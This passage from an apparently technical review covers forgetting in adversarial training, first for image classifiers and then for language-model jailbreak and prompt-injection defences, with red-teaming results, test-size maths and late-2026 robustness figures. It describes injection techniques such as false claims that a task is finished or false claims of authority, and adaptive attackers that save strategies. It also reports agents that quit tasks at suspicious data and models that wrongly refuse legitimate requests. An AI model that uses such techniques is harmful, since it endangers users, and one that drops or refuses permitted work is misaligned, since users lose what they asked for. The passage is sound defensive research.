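The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes old attacks into each update. Replay is often difficult in other continual learning settings because the developer may no longer have the old data, but a defender who still has the attack procedure can generate new attacks against the current weights. For language models, this is a reason to keep the attacker models as well as the text of their attacks, since saved attacks become less effective as the defended model changes.

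Dai and colleagues tried replay with two of the objectives described earlier. The worst-case objective runs every known attack on every image, while the failure-weighted draw runs only one attack per batch.

Failure-weighted replay had no visible downside at the spatial update. The model reached 54.27% under spatial attacks, practically the same as without replay, and kept 57.88% under $\ell_2$ attacks instead of 45.45%. The update took 2.40 hours instead of 2.78, probably because $\ell_2$ attacks are faster to generate than spatial ones.

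Worst-case replay protects better, with a final union accuracy of 36.02% against 29.44% for failure-weighted updates, but it slows down as the list of attacks grows. Its three updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours, while the failure-weighted updates took 2.40, 2.27 and 2.34 hours. A defender with dozens of known attackers would probably not have time to run them all on every example during an urgent update.

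### Penalising how far an attack moves the outputs

Dai and colleagues' own remedy changes the loss function. It uses the network's logits, which are the raw scores it gives each class before converting them into probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the list of logits for image $x$, and let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the furthest that each of two attacks can move those logits from their values on the unaltered image. $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the model's average losses under the two attacks, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the higher one. For $n$ images drawn at random, the following holds with probability at least $1-\rho$:

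$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

- $d_j(x)$ is the largest value of $\lVert h(z)-h(x)\rVert_2$, the straight-line distance between two lists of logits, over every altered image $z$ that attack $j$ can make from $x$.
- $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move.
- $D = M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$ allows for error from using a sample of images, and $M_2$ is the highest possible loss. If $M_2$ is 1, then with 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $D$ is about 0.014.

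The proof follows a single image. One attack moves its logits to a point A and the other moves them to a point B, so the two losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance from A to B. That distance can't exceed the distance from A back to the original logits plus the distance from there to B. If one attack can move the logits by 3 units and the other by 2, and $M_1$ is 1, the losses differ by at most 5. Averaging over the images and adding $D$ gives the theorem. (The proof treats the difference between two losses as having a range of $M_2$. It can actually run from $-M_2$ to $M_2$, which doubles $D$ but leaves the rest of the bound unchanged.)

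The theorem suggests adding these distances to the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(x_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on attacked images, $m$ is the number of training images, $d(x_i)$ is the furthest that the attack in use can move the logits of image $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model does well under the attack it trains on, and neither attack can move its logits far, it must also do fairly well under the other attack. The usual loss has to stay in the objective because a network that gives every image the same logits would have no gap between attacks but couldn't classify images.

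The argument has two gaps. The penalty shrinks the distance only for the attack in use, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the distance for a different attack will shrink too. The theorem also compares two attacks on one model, whereas explaining forgetting requires comparing the same attack on two successive models. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover this.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. When each update used only the newest attack, adding the penalty kept $\ell_2$ accuracy at 62.22% after the spatial update, compared with 45.45% without it. Spatial accuracy after the $\ell_\infty$ update was 47.33% with the penalty and 11.17% without it. The penalty slows forgetting, but the model still needs replay, because spatial accuracy fell to 25.77% after the recolouring update and union accuracy was only 19.2%.

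To save time, Dai and colleagues use a single step to search for the largest movement. They also tried replacing the search with random noise, which helped during initial training but, during fine-tuning, lowered union accuracy for many pairs of attacks.

### Four attacks in sequence

The next table compares the two kinds of replay with the penalty, which Dai and colleagues combined with failure-weighted replay. Each cell gives union accuracy on the attacks known at that stage, followed by training hours.

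| Newest attack | Worst-case replay | Failure-weighted replay | Failure-weighted replay with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ (initial) | 69.70%, 8.68 h | 69.70%, 8.68 h | 69.84%, 17.17 h |
| Spatial | 51.32%, 4.00 h | 48.13%, 2.40 h | 55.83%, 3.47 h |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 35.18%, 5.62 h | 28.96%, 2.27 h | 35.68%, 2.87 h |
| Recolouring | 36.02%, 8.45 h | 29.44%, 2.34 h | 34.92%, 3.35 h |
| Total time | 26.75 h | 15.69 h | 26.86 h |

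Union accuracy tends to decrease down each column because the model has to resist more attacks at each stage. Training from scratch on all four attacks at once, with the worst-case objective, reached 37.44% in 61 hours.

Worst-case replay and the penalty ended about equal, after about the same total training time. They differ in when the defender spends the hours. With the penalty, 17.17 of the 26.86 hours come before any new attack appears, and no later update takes longer than 3.47 hours. With worst-case replay, the last update alone takes 8.45 hours, while attackers are already using the new attack. For a defender who cares about response time, this is the main argument for the penalty. (An appendix to the same paper gives 11.15 hours for the penalised initial training, which would lower the total to 20.84.)

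Most of the penalty's benefit came from the initial training. Before being trained on any of the three later attacks, the penalised model had a union accuracy of 31.27% across all four attacks, compared with 1.24% without the penalty. The three updates added less than four percentage points.

Between those two figures, union accuracy across all four attacks dropped to 15.29% after the spatial update, because accuracy under the still undiscovered $\ell_\infty$ attack had fallen from 34.00% to 15.36%. During that period, anyone who discovered the $\ell_\infty$ attack would have had more success against the updated model than against the old one.

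#### Other datasets and another starting attack

The CIFAR-10 results are unusually favourable to fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried a different order on all three datasets, beginning with $\ell_\infty$ and ending with $\ell_2$. The table gives the final union accuracy.

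| Dataset | First attack | From scratch, worst case | Worst-case replay | Failure-weighted replay | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 37.44% | 36.02% | 29.44% | 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 37.44% | 41.48% | 37.23% | 38.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 18.74% | 14.55% | 10.57% | 8.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 19.15% | 18.61% | 15.83% | 15.96% |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 55.31% | 41.40% | 36.31% | 42.62% |
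| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 55.31% | 54.19% | 50.55% | 51.95% |

Training from scratch beat every kind of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, by up to 13 points over the best of them. The penalty added five or six points in two of the three sequences that began with $\ell_2$, but lowered the score in the third. It added about one point or less in the sequences that began with $\ell_\infty$.

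The choice of first attack mattered more than the penalty. Starting with $\ell_\infty$ improved every fine-tuned result in the table, and worst-case replay then scored above training from scratch or within about one point of it. On CIFAR-10, even plain failure-weighted replay then matched training from scratch, and took 14.73 hours in total instead of 61.

A likely reason is that the $\ell_\infty$ model began with broader protection. On ImageNette, its union accuracy across all four attacks was 50.32% before any fine-tuning, while the $\ell_2$ model's was 3.16%. Dai and colleagues regard the choice of first attack as an open question, though a defender can choose only among the attacks known at the start.

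### Separate experts for different attacks

All these methods store every defence in the same weights. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) tries to keep the defences partly separate. Its method, DDeR, freezes a large image model and adds a set of small trainable modules called experts. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that uses an image's features to select experts and set the weight of each.

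The attack type is unknown at test time, so a component called the sentinel picks the router by comparing the image's features with a learned description of each attack. To train the sentinel without storing old images, DDeR records the mean and spread of the features for each earlier attack and uses them to generate artificial examples. The experts are shared across attacks, so training on a new attack can still weaken the defence against earlier ones. To limit this, DDeR averages the most active experts' new weights with their old ones after each update.

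After training on five attacks in turn on ImageNet, DDeR had between 67.38% and 69.79% accuracy under each attack, and 70.34% on unaltered images. The strongest competitor, which stores and replays old samples, had between 56.84% and 59.41% accuracy under attack. DDeR also trained only 58,000 parameters, compared with more than 80 million for each of the other methods.

Removing components showed where the gain came from. A plain model that learned the attacks in sequence scored between 46% and 58%. Experts with one shared router raised this to between 54% and 62%, and separate routers with a sentinel raised it to between 64% and 68%. The artificial examples accounted for the rest of the gain.

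Those five attacks differ mostly in how they search for small changes to pixel values, so they are a mild test of forgetting. When the sequence contained $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, which allow different kinds of change, DDeR's reported union accuracy was 38.21% and the same competitor's was 36.94%. Even these figures may be too high, because every method's union accuracy equals its accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks. This suggests that the researchers took the lowest of the three accuracies instead of counting the images classified correctly under all three attacks.

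An attacker could also target the sentinel, like the selection step in the combined specialist models described earlier. The main tests of DDeR use standard attacks, none designed to mislead the sentinel.

### Forgetting in language models

The cause of forgetting also applies to language models, because they keep their defences in shared weights and an update on one jailbreak includes no training on the others. It is much less clear how badly they forget. A direct test would fine-tune one model on a series of jailbreaks, with and without replay, and measure how well it resists every earlier jailbreak after each step. The closest experiments include a precaution against forgetting and mostly report how well the resulting model works.

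Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds of attack and defence. Their attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, begins with strategies taken from ten research papers on jailbreaks. It revises its failed attempts and saves the successful ones. To limit forgetting, the researchers fine-tune the original model in each round instead of the latest defender. They train it on the saved jailbreaks, paired with refusals, and on 20,000 ordinary conversations.

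Across six tests of known attacks, the average success rate fell from 15.0% to 0.2% after one round and 0.0% after two. Most of the drop came from one attack, which hides requests in computer code and had succeeded 68.5% of the time. The second round undid none of the gains from the first. But there were only two rounds, and the main experiments included no defender trained on the rounds in sequence for comparison, so we can't tell how much the precaution helped.

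The mean score on a set of standard tests of general abilities stayed at about 56%, but mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and instruction-following from 60.1% to 54.1%. A large gain on one coding test helped offset these losses in the mean. Defenders who check for forgetting should therefore look at separate scores for each ability and each attack.

For prompt injection, the CoER experiments come closest to a test of replay. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with and without past opponents and measured how often it finished its task safely under adaptive attack. In a single comparison, the rate was 51.73% when the attacker and defender faced only current opponents, 52.15% when the defender also faced past ones, and 54.09% when both did. These differences are small, and the measure covers only one attacker, so the results don't show how much the agent had forgotten about earlier attackers.

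In a further test, Zhang and colleagues pitted the final agent against four old attackers, each of which made two attempts at each of 1,187 cases. The first attempt succeeded in 0.25% of cases, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 4.97%. The agent therefore kept most of its resistance to old attackers, although a test with only one attempt would have made it look about 20 times safer. The remaining failures may come from defences the agent forgot or from weaknesses it always had, and telling these apart would require scores for its earlier versions.

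The output penalty may be related to activation consistency training, which aims to make a model process a prompt the same way with and without an attack around it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* reports that this training cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 62.6% to 0.0% on Qwen3-8B, and from 73.5% to 11.2% on Gemma-4-E4B-it. These results compare each model before and after training, but don't track it through a series of new attacks.

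Replaying old attackers and testing against all of them after every update, as the image experiments suggest, probably helps against jailbreaks too. The effects may differ in size, though, because many jailbreaks disguise the same harmful requests. Training on one may therefore reinforce the defence against another, whereas training on the spatial and $\ell_2$ attacks changed the image model in conflicting ways.

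Retraining an image classifier means starting again from random weights, which took 61 hours instead of three or four in Dai and colleagues' experiments. For a language model, Wang, Qin and colleagues restarted from a finished model and repeated only the safety training. When that is possible, full retraining may take little longer than an update with replay, and it avoids the damage that accumulates over successive updates.

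### When to fine-tune and when to retrain

Dai and colleagues say that it remains unclear, in theory and in practice, which approach is better. A defender can often use both, by releasing a fine-tuned model quickly and replacing it with a retrained one later. The retrained model is worth its cost if

$$N\,(p_f - p_r)\,(G - W)\,h \;>\; c$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a day, and $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the attack success rates against the fine-tuned and retrained models. $G$ is the number of days from the release of the fine-tuned model until another new attack forces an update, $W$ is how many days later the retrained model is ready, $h$ is the harm from one successful attack and $c$ is the cost of retraining. The success rates should assume that attackers use whichever known attack works best, because an average could hide a forgotten defence.

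Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, 6% succeed against the fine-tuned model and 4% would succeed against a retrained one that takes ten days longer. If the next new attack arrives after 40 days, retraining prevents 20 successful attacks a day for 30 days, or 600. If new attacks arrive every ten days, the retrained model is out of date as soon as it is ready. (The formula slightly undervalues retraining, since a better model is also a better starting point for later updates.)

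The defender won't know $p_r$ in advance, but the current model's resistance to the new attack is a rough indication. On all three image datasets, worst-case replay came closer to training from scratch when the starting model already had some resistance to the later attacks. A reasonable rule is to fine-tune first, replaying every known attacker, and to release the result if the earlier defences hold. If the current model has almost no resistance to the new attack, the defender should start full retraining at the same time as fine-tuning. Otherwise, the defender should start full retraining only if fine-tuning fails to restore the earlier defences or retraining comes out better under the formula.

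## Testing the updated model before release

The updated model has to pass several checks before release, whether the defender fine-tuned it or retrained it from scratch. The table lists them in a sensible order, starting with tests against attacks the defender already has.

| Check | Likely reason for a failure | Step to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The new attack | Training was too short, or the reproduced attack differs from the real one | Compare the training cases with the original report, then train again |
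| Reworded versions of it | The model learned the wording of the training cases | Generate more varied cases, then train again |
| All earlier attacks | The update weakened an older defence | Repeat the update with replay, or retrain from the start |
| Held-out attackers | The attacker set covers too few techniques | Add attackers that use other techniques, then train again |
| An attacker retrained against the updated model | The model resists only its old opponent's habits | Add the retrained attacker to the set and run another round |
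| Ordinary tasks | Training damaged other abilities | Add ordinary examples or weaken the training attacks, then train again |
| Wrongly refused requests | The model mistakes harmless features for signs of an attack | Add harmless examples that resemble the attack, then train again |

Retraining an attacker is usually the slowest check, so the defender can start it first and run the others in the meantime. No model is likely to beat a retrained attacker every time. In the Go experiments, a retrained attacker still won games after nine rounds of defence. A realistic requirement is that the new model does clearly better than the old one when both face attackers with the same budget.

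Tests on earlier attacks need a separate score for each place where an attack can appear, because training against attacks in one place can make the model more vulnerable in another. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

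A held-out attacker is useful only while it stays out of training. If the defender trains on its attacks after a failure, the next test needs a different attacker. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences looked effective when first published but later did poorly on more varied data and attacks. Some held-out attackers should also specialise in a single technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google figures in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one particular technique. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

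### When more training attacks made a model weaker

A study from November 2026 suggests that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the study, by a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada and two other universities. The team ran two published attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

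The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that had not been used to train either one. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it in 47.5% of test cases, while the highest rate against the other copy was 27.5%.

These rates come from only 40 cases, with 19 hijackings for one copy and 11 for the other. If the two copies were equally robust, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried, but this adds little evidence, because four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. The team also chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the undefended model. The rates therefore measure performance on known weak spots and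 would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The proposed cause is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could pass its check with trivial edits, such as changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. By the Waterloo team's own measure, both collections added little that was new after the early part of the attackers' training.

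This would explain why thousands of extra attacks added so little. It doesn't fully explain why the larger collection did worse, since both tools produced repetitive attacks. RL-Hammer's few techniques may have been closer to those in the test.

The team's remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Agents with standard training can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

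On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases against the three models tested this way. The defended Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training, or about three more tasks out of 97. PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent's behaviour, so these results don't show how much the extra variety contributed.

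### Parallel attack generation can add copies without adding coverage

Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that added machine-generated attacks, most of them built on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of a family of attacks the model had not trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Damianakis and Psounis found that an attacker can succeed more often while using fewer techniques. They sorted working injections into 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but used 21 techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI covers more techniques because it writes an injection for each of 132 narrower variations and then reworks the ones that fail. The researchers did not train a defender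 on the results, so they haven't shown that this wider coverage makes a model more robust.

A defender who uses more machines to generate attacks faster may still collect few examples of rare techniques. Suppose five techniques account for 99.9% of an attacker's successes, and 25 others account for the rest. A collection of 4,000 working attacks would contain about four examples of those 25 techniques. Ten times as many machines could produce 40,000 attacks in the same time, but only about 40 would use the rarer techniques, so the model would still train almost entirely on the five common ones.

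The defender could instead assign different techniques to different machines. If all 30 techniques were equally easy to get working, even the original 4,000 attacks would include about 133 examples of each. In practice some techniques will fail far more often, so the machines assigned to those will need more attempts. Counting the techniques before training shows whether the extra machines have added anything new, and takes little time compared with a wasted training run.

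### Fixed attacks and attackers trained against the model

A fixed collection of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026) compared two defences on five models, using both fixed attacks and an attacker trained separately against each defended model.

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to match its activations on an attacked prompt to the original model's activations on the clean prompt. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text, and ACT compares them at the last few tokens before the answer begins. The rival method, BCT, trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer for both prompts.

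The next table gives jailbreak success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well.

| Model | ACT, fixed attacks | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, fixed attacks | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 0% (0–4) | 18.4% (12.0–27.2) | 30% (22–40) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) | 14% (8–22) | 51.0% (41.3–60.7) | 36% (27–46) |
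| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) | 33% (29–37) | 14.3% (8.7–22.6) | 57% (53–61) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) | 0% (0–4) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 15.3% (9–24) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) | 1% (0–6) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1% (0–6) |

On Gemma, the fixed attacks succeed at almost the same rate against both defences, but the trained attacker succeeds far more often against BCT than against the other defence. Phi-4 with BCT appears to stop every fixed attack, yet the trained attacker still gets through. A trained attacker can also be the weaker test. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded less often than the fixed attacks, even with 40 attempts at each request. A defender should therefore run both tests and take the higher success rate seriously.

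The contrast was much larger for prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time after ACT and 2.5% after BCT. The paper reports no intervals for these rates, but treating the 832 attempts as independent gives about 0.3–1.6% and 1.7–3.8%. The trained attacker broke 59.3% of examples after ACT (interval 49.8–68.1%) and 94.4% after BCT (88.4–97.4%), compared with 96.3% on the undefended model (90.9–98.6%).

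Part of this gap comes from counting an example as broken if any one of eight attempts succeeded. But even if only one attempt succeeded in each broken example, 7.4% of the attempts against ACT would have succeeded, about ten times the rate for fixed injections.

Fixed tests can also make the weaker defense look stronger. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections from the same collection succeeded 27.6% of the time against BCT and 39.3% against ACT, but the trained attacker broke 57.4% of examples with BCT (48.0–66.3) and 37.0% with ACT (28.5–46.4).

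The attacker's ability matters as much as its freedom to adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, uses up to 16 agents that share notes while they search for an injection. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the agents ran on three weaker Gemini models, but in only 87 when they ran on Argon itself.

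Attackers also improve when they can carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 scenarios when it started without stored strategies and saved none, and in 95 when it could save what worked. A release test that doesn't let the attacker save strategies could therefore miss about a third of the scenarios where an attacker that can save them would succeed.

### Ordinary tasks and wrongly refused requests

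A robustness score can improve because the model has stopped working properly. Phi-4 with BCT resisted the trained prompt-injection attacker somewhat better than Phi-4 with ACT. But the BCT model's accuracy on a set of simple tasks without any attack fell from 69.6% to 6.7%, which is too low for release. The ACT model scored 66.8% on the same tasks.

The defender should also measure how often the model finishes the user's task while under attack, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

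Tests for wrongly refused requests should include harmless requests that look suspicious, because a model that refuses these can still answer obviously harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

A developer may knowingly accept some false alarms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026), the company set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless uses because the model had become more capable. These classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

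### How many attempts a test needs

Low attack success rates are hard to measure. If a model's true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. If another model's true rate is 1%, there is a 26% chance that at least two of 100 attempts will succeed. A test of 100 attempts per model can therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

The number of independent attempts needed on each model is roughly

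$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The constant 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For 1% and 2%, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.0295 / 0.0001$, or about 2,300 attempts on each model. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200.

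Repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one, because a model that fails a scenario once is likely to fail it again. With $m$ attempts per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the total number of attempts has to grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and each model needs about 8,500 attempts. Testing both models on the same scenarios can reduce this number.

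Judging errors can also distort the measured success rate. If an automatic judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a true rate of 1% will look like about 2%, and making more attempts won't correct it. To limit such errors, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) sent every apparent success to five judge models and counted it only if at least four agreed.

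A perfect score also leaves some doubt. After $n$ independent attempts without a success, the true attack success rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of browser agents running on Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The true rate in scenarios of the same kind could therefore be as high as 2.3%. To rule out a rate above 1%, a defender would need about 300 scenarios without a successful attack.

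If an agent takes 50 actions per run, testing two models 2,300 times each takes 230,000 actions, but many machines can share the work.

### Why a low rate still matters

At 1,000 attempts a day, attackers would succeed 300 times in 30 days with a 1% success rate and 600 times with a 2% rate. An attacker who can retry against the same target is also much more likely to succeed than one who tries only once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts at 1% and after 35 at 2%.

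Repeated attempts at an attack aren't independent, so the defender has to measure the effect of retries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten, close to the measured rate, but over 99% with 100. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

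The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. A defender should therefore report a separate rate for each setting where people will use the model.

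### Results from late 2026

The Google DeepMind report gives the widest recent comparison of models under one strong attacker. Its scenarios use harmless goals, such as making the agent record a false health reading when the user asked it to book a lesson. This tests whether the model follows planted instructions when training to avoid harmful actions can't help it resist. The table shows the share of the 100 scenarios in which the attacking agents succeeded when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

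| Defended model | Within 150 attempts | With the full budget of up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon's 13% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 21%, so its lead over the others is not due to chance. Google had switched off the defences it normally runs around its Gemini models, so its products should do better than this. But in the same report, recent Gemini models score under 1% on attacks reused from a public contest between human testers. A defender who tested only with those attacks might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

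Claude Haiku 5.5 did well in an independent test, also from November 2026. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against it on 97 AgentDojo scenarios, and none succeeded in more than six (6.2%, with an interval of about 3% to 13%). However, AutoPI's injections came from a mid-sized open model, and the Gemini results suggest that a stronger attacker would succeed more often. OpenAI's September figure of 0.21% for indirect injections against GPT-6 Astra isn't comparable with either test because it is an average over single attempts.

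*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. All three resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

Human testers are another source of attacks that the defender hasn't trained on. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes an indirect prompt injection contest that opened in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, skilled testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust and fewer people now have the skill and interest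 to attack them. Human testing is therefore getting slower to arrange, and more computing power does little to speed it up.
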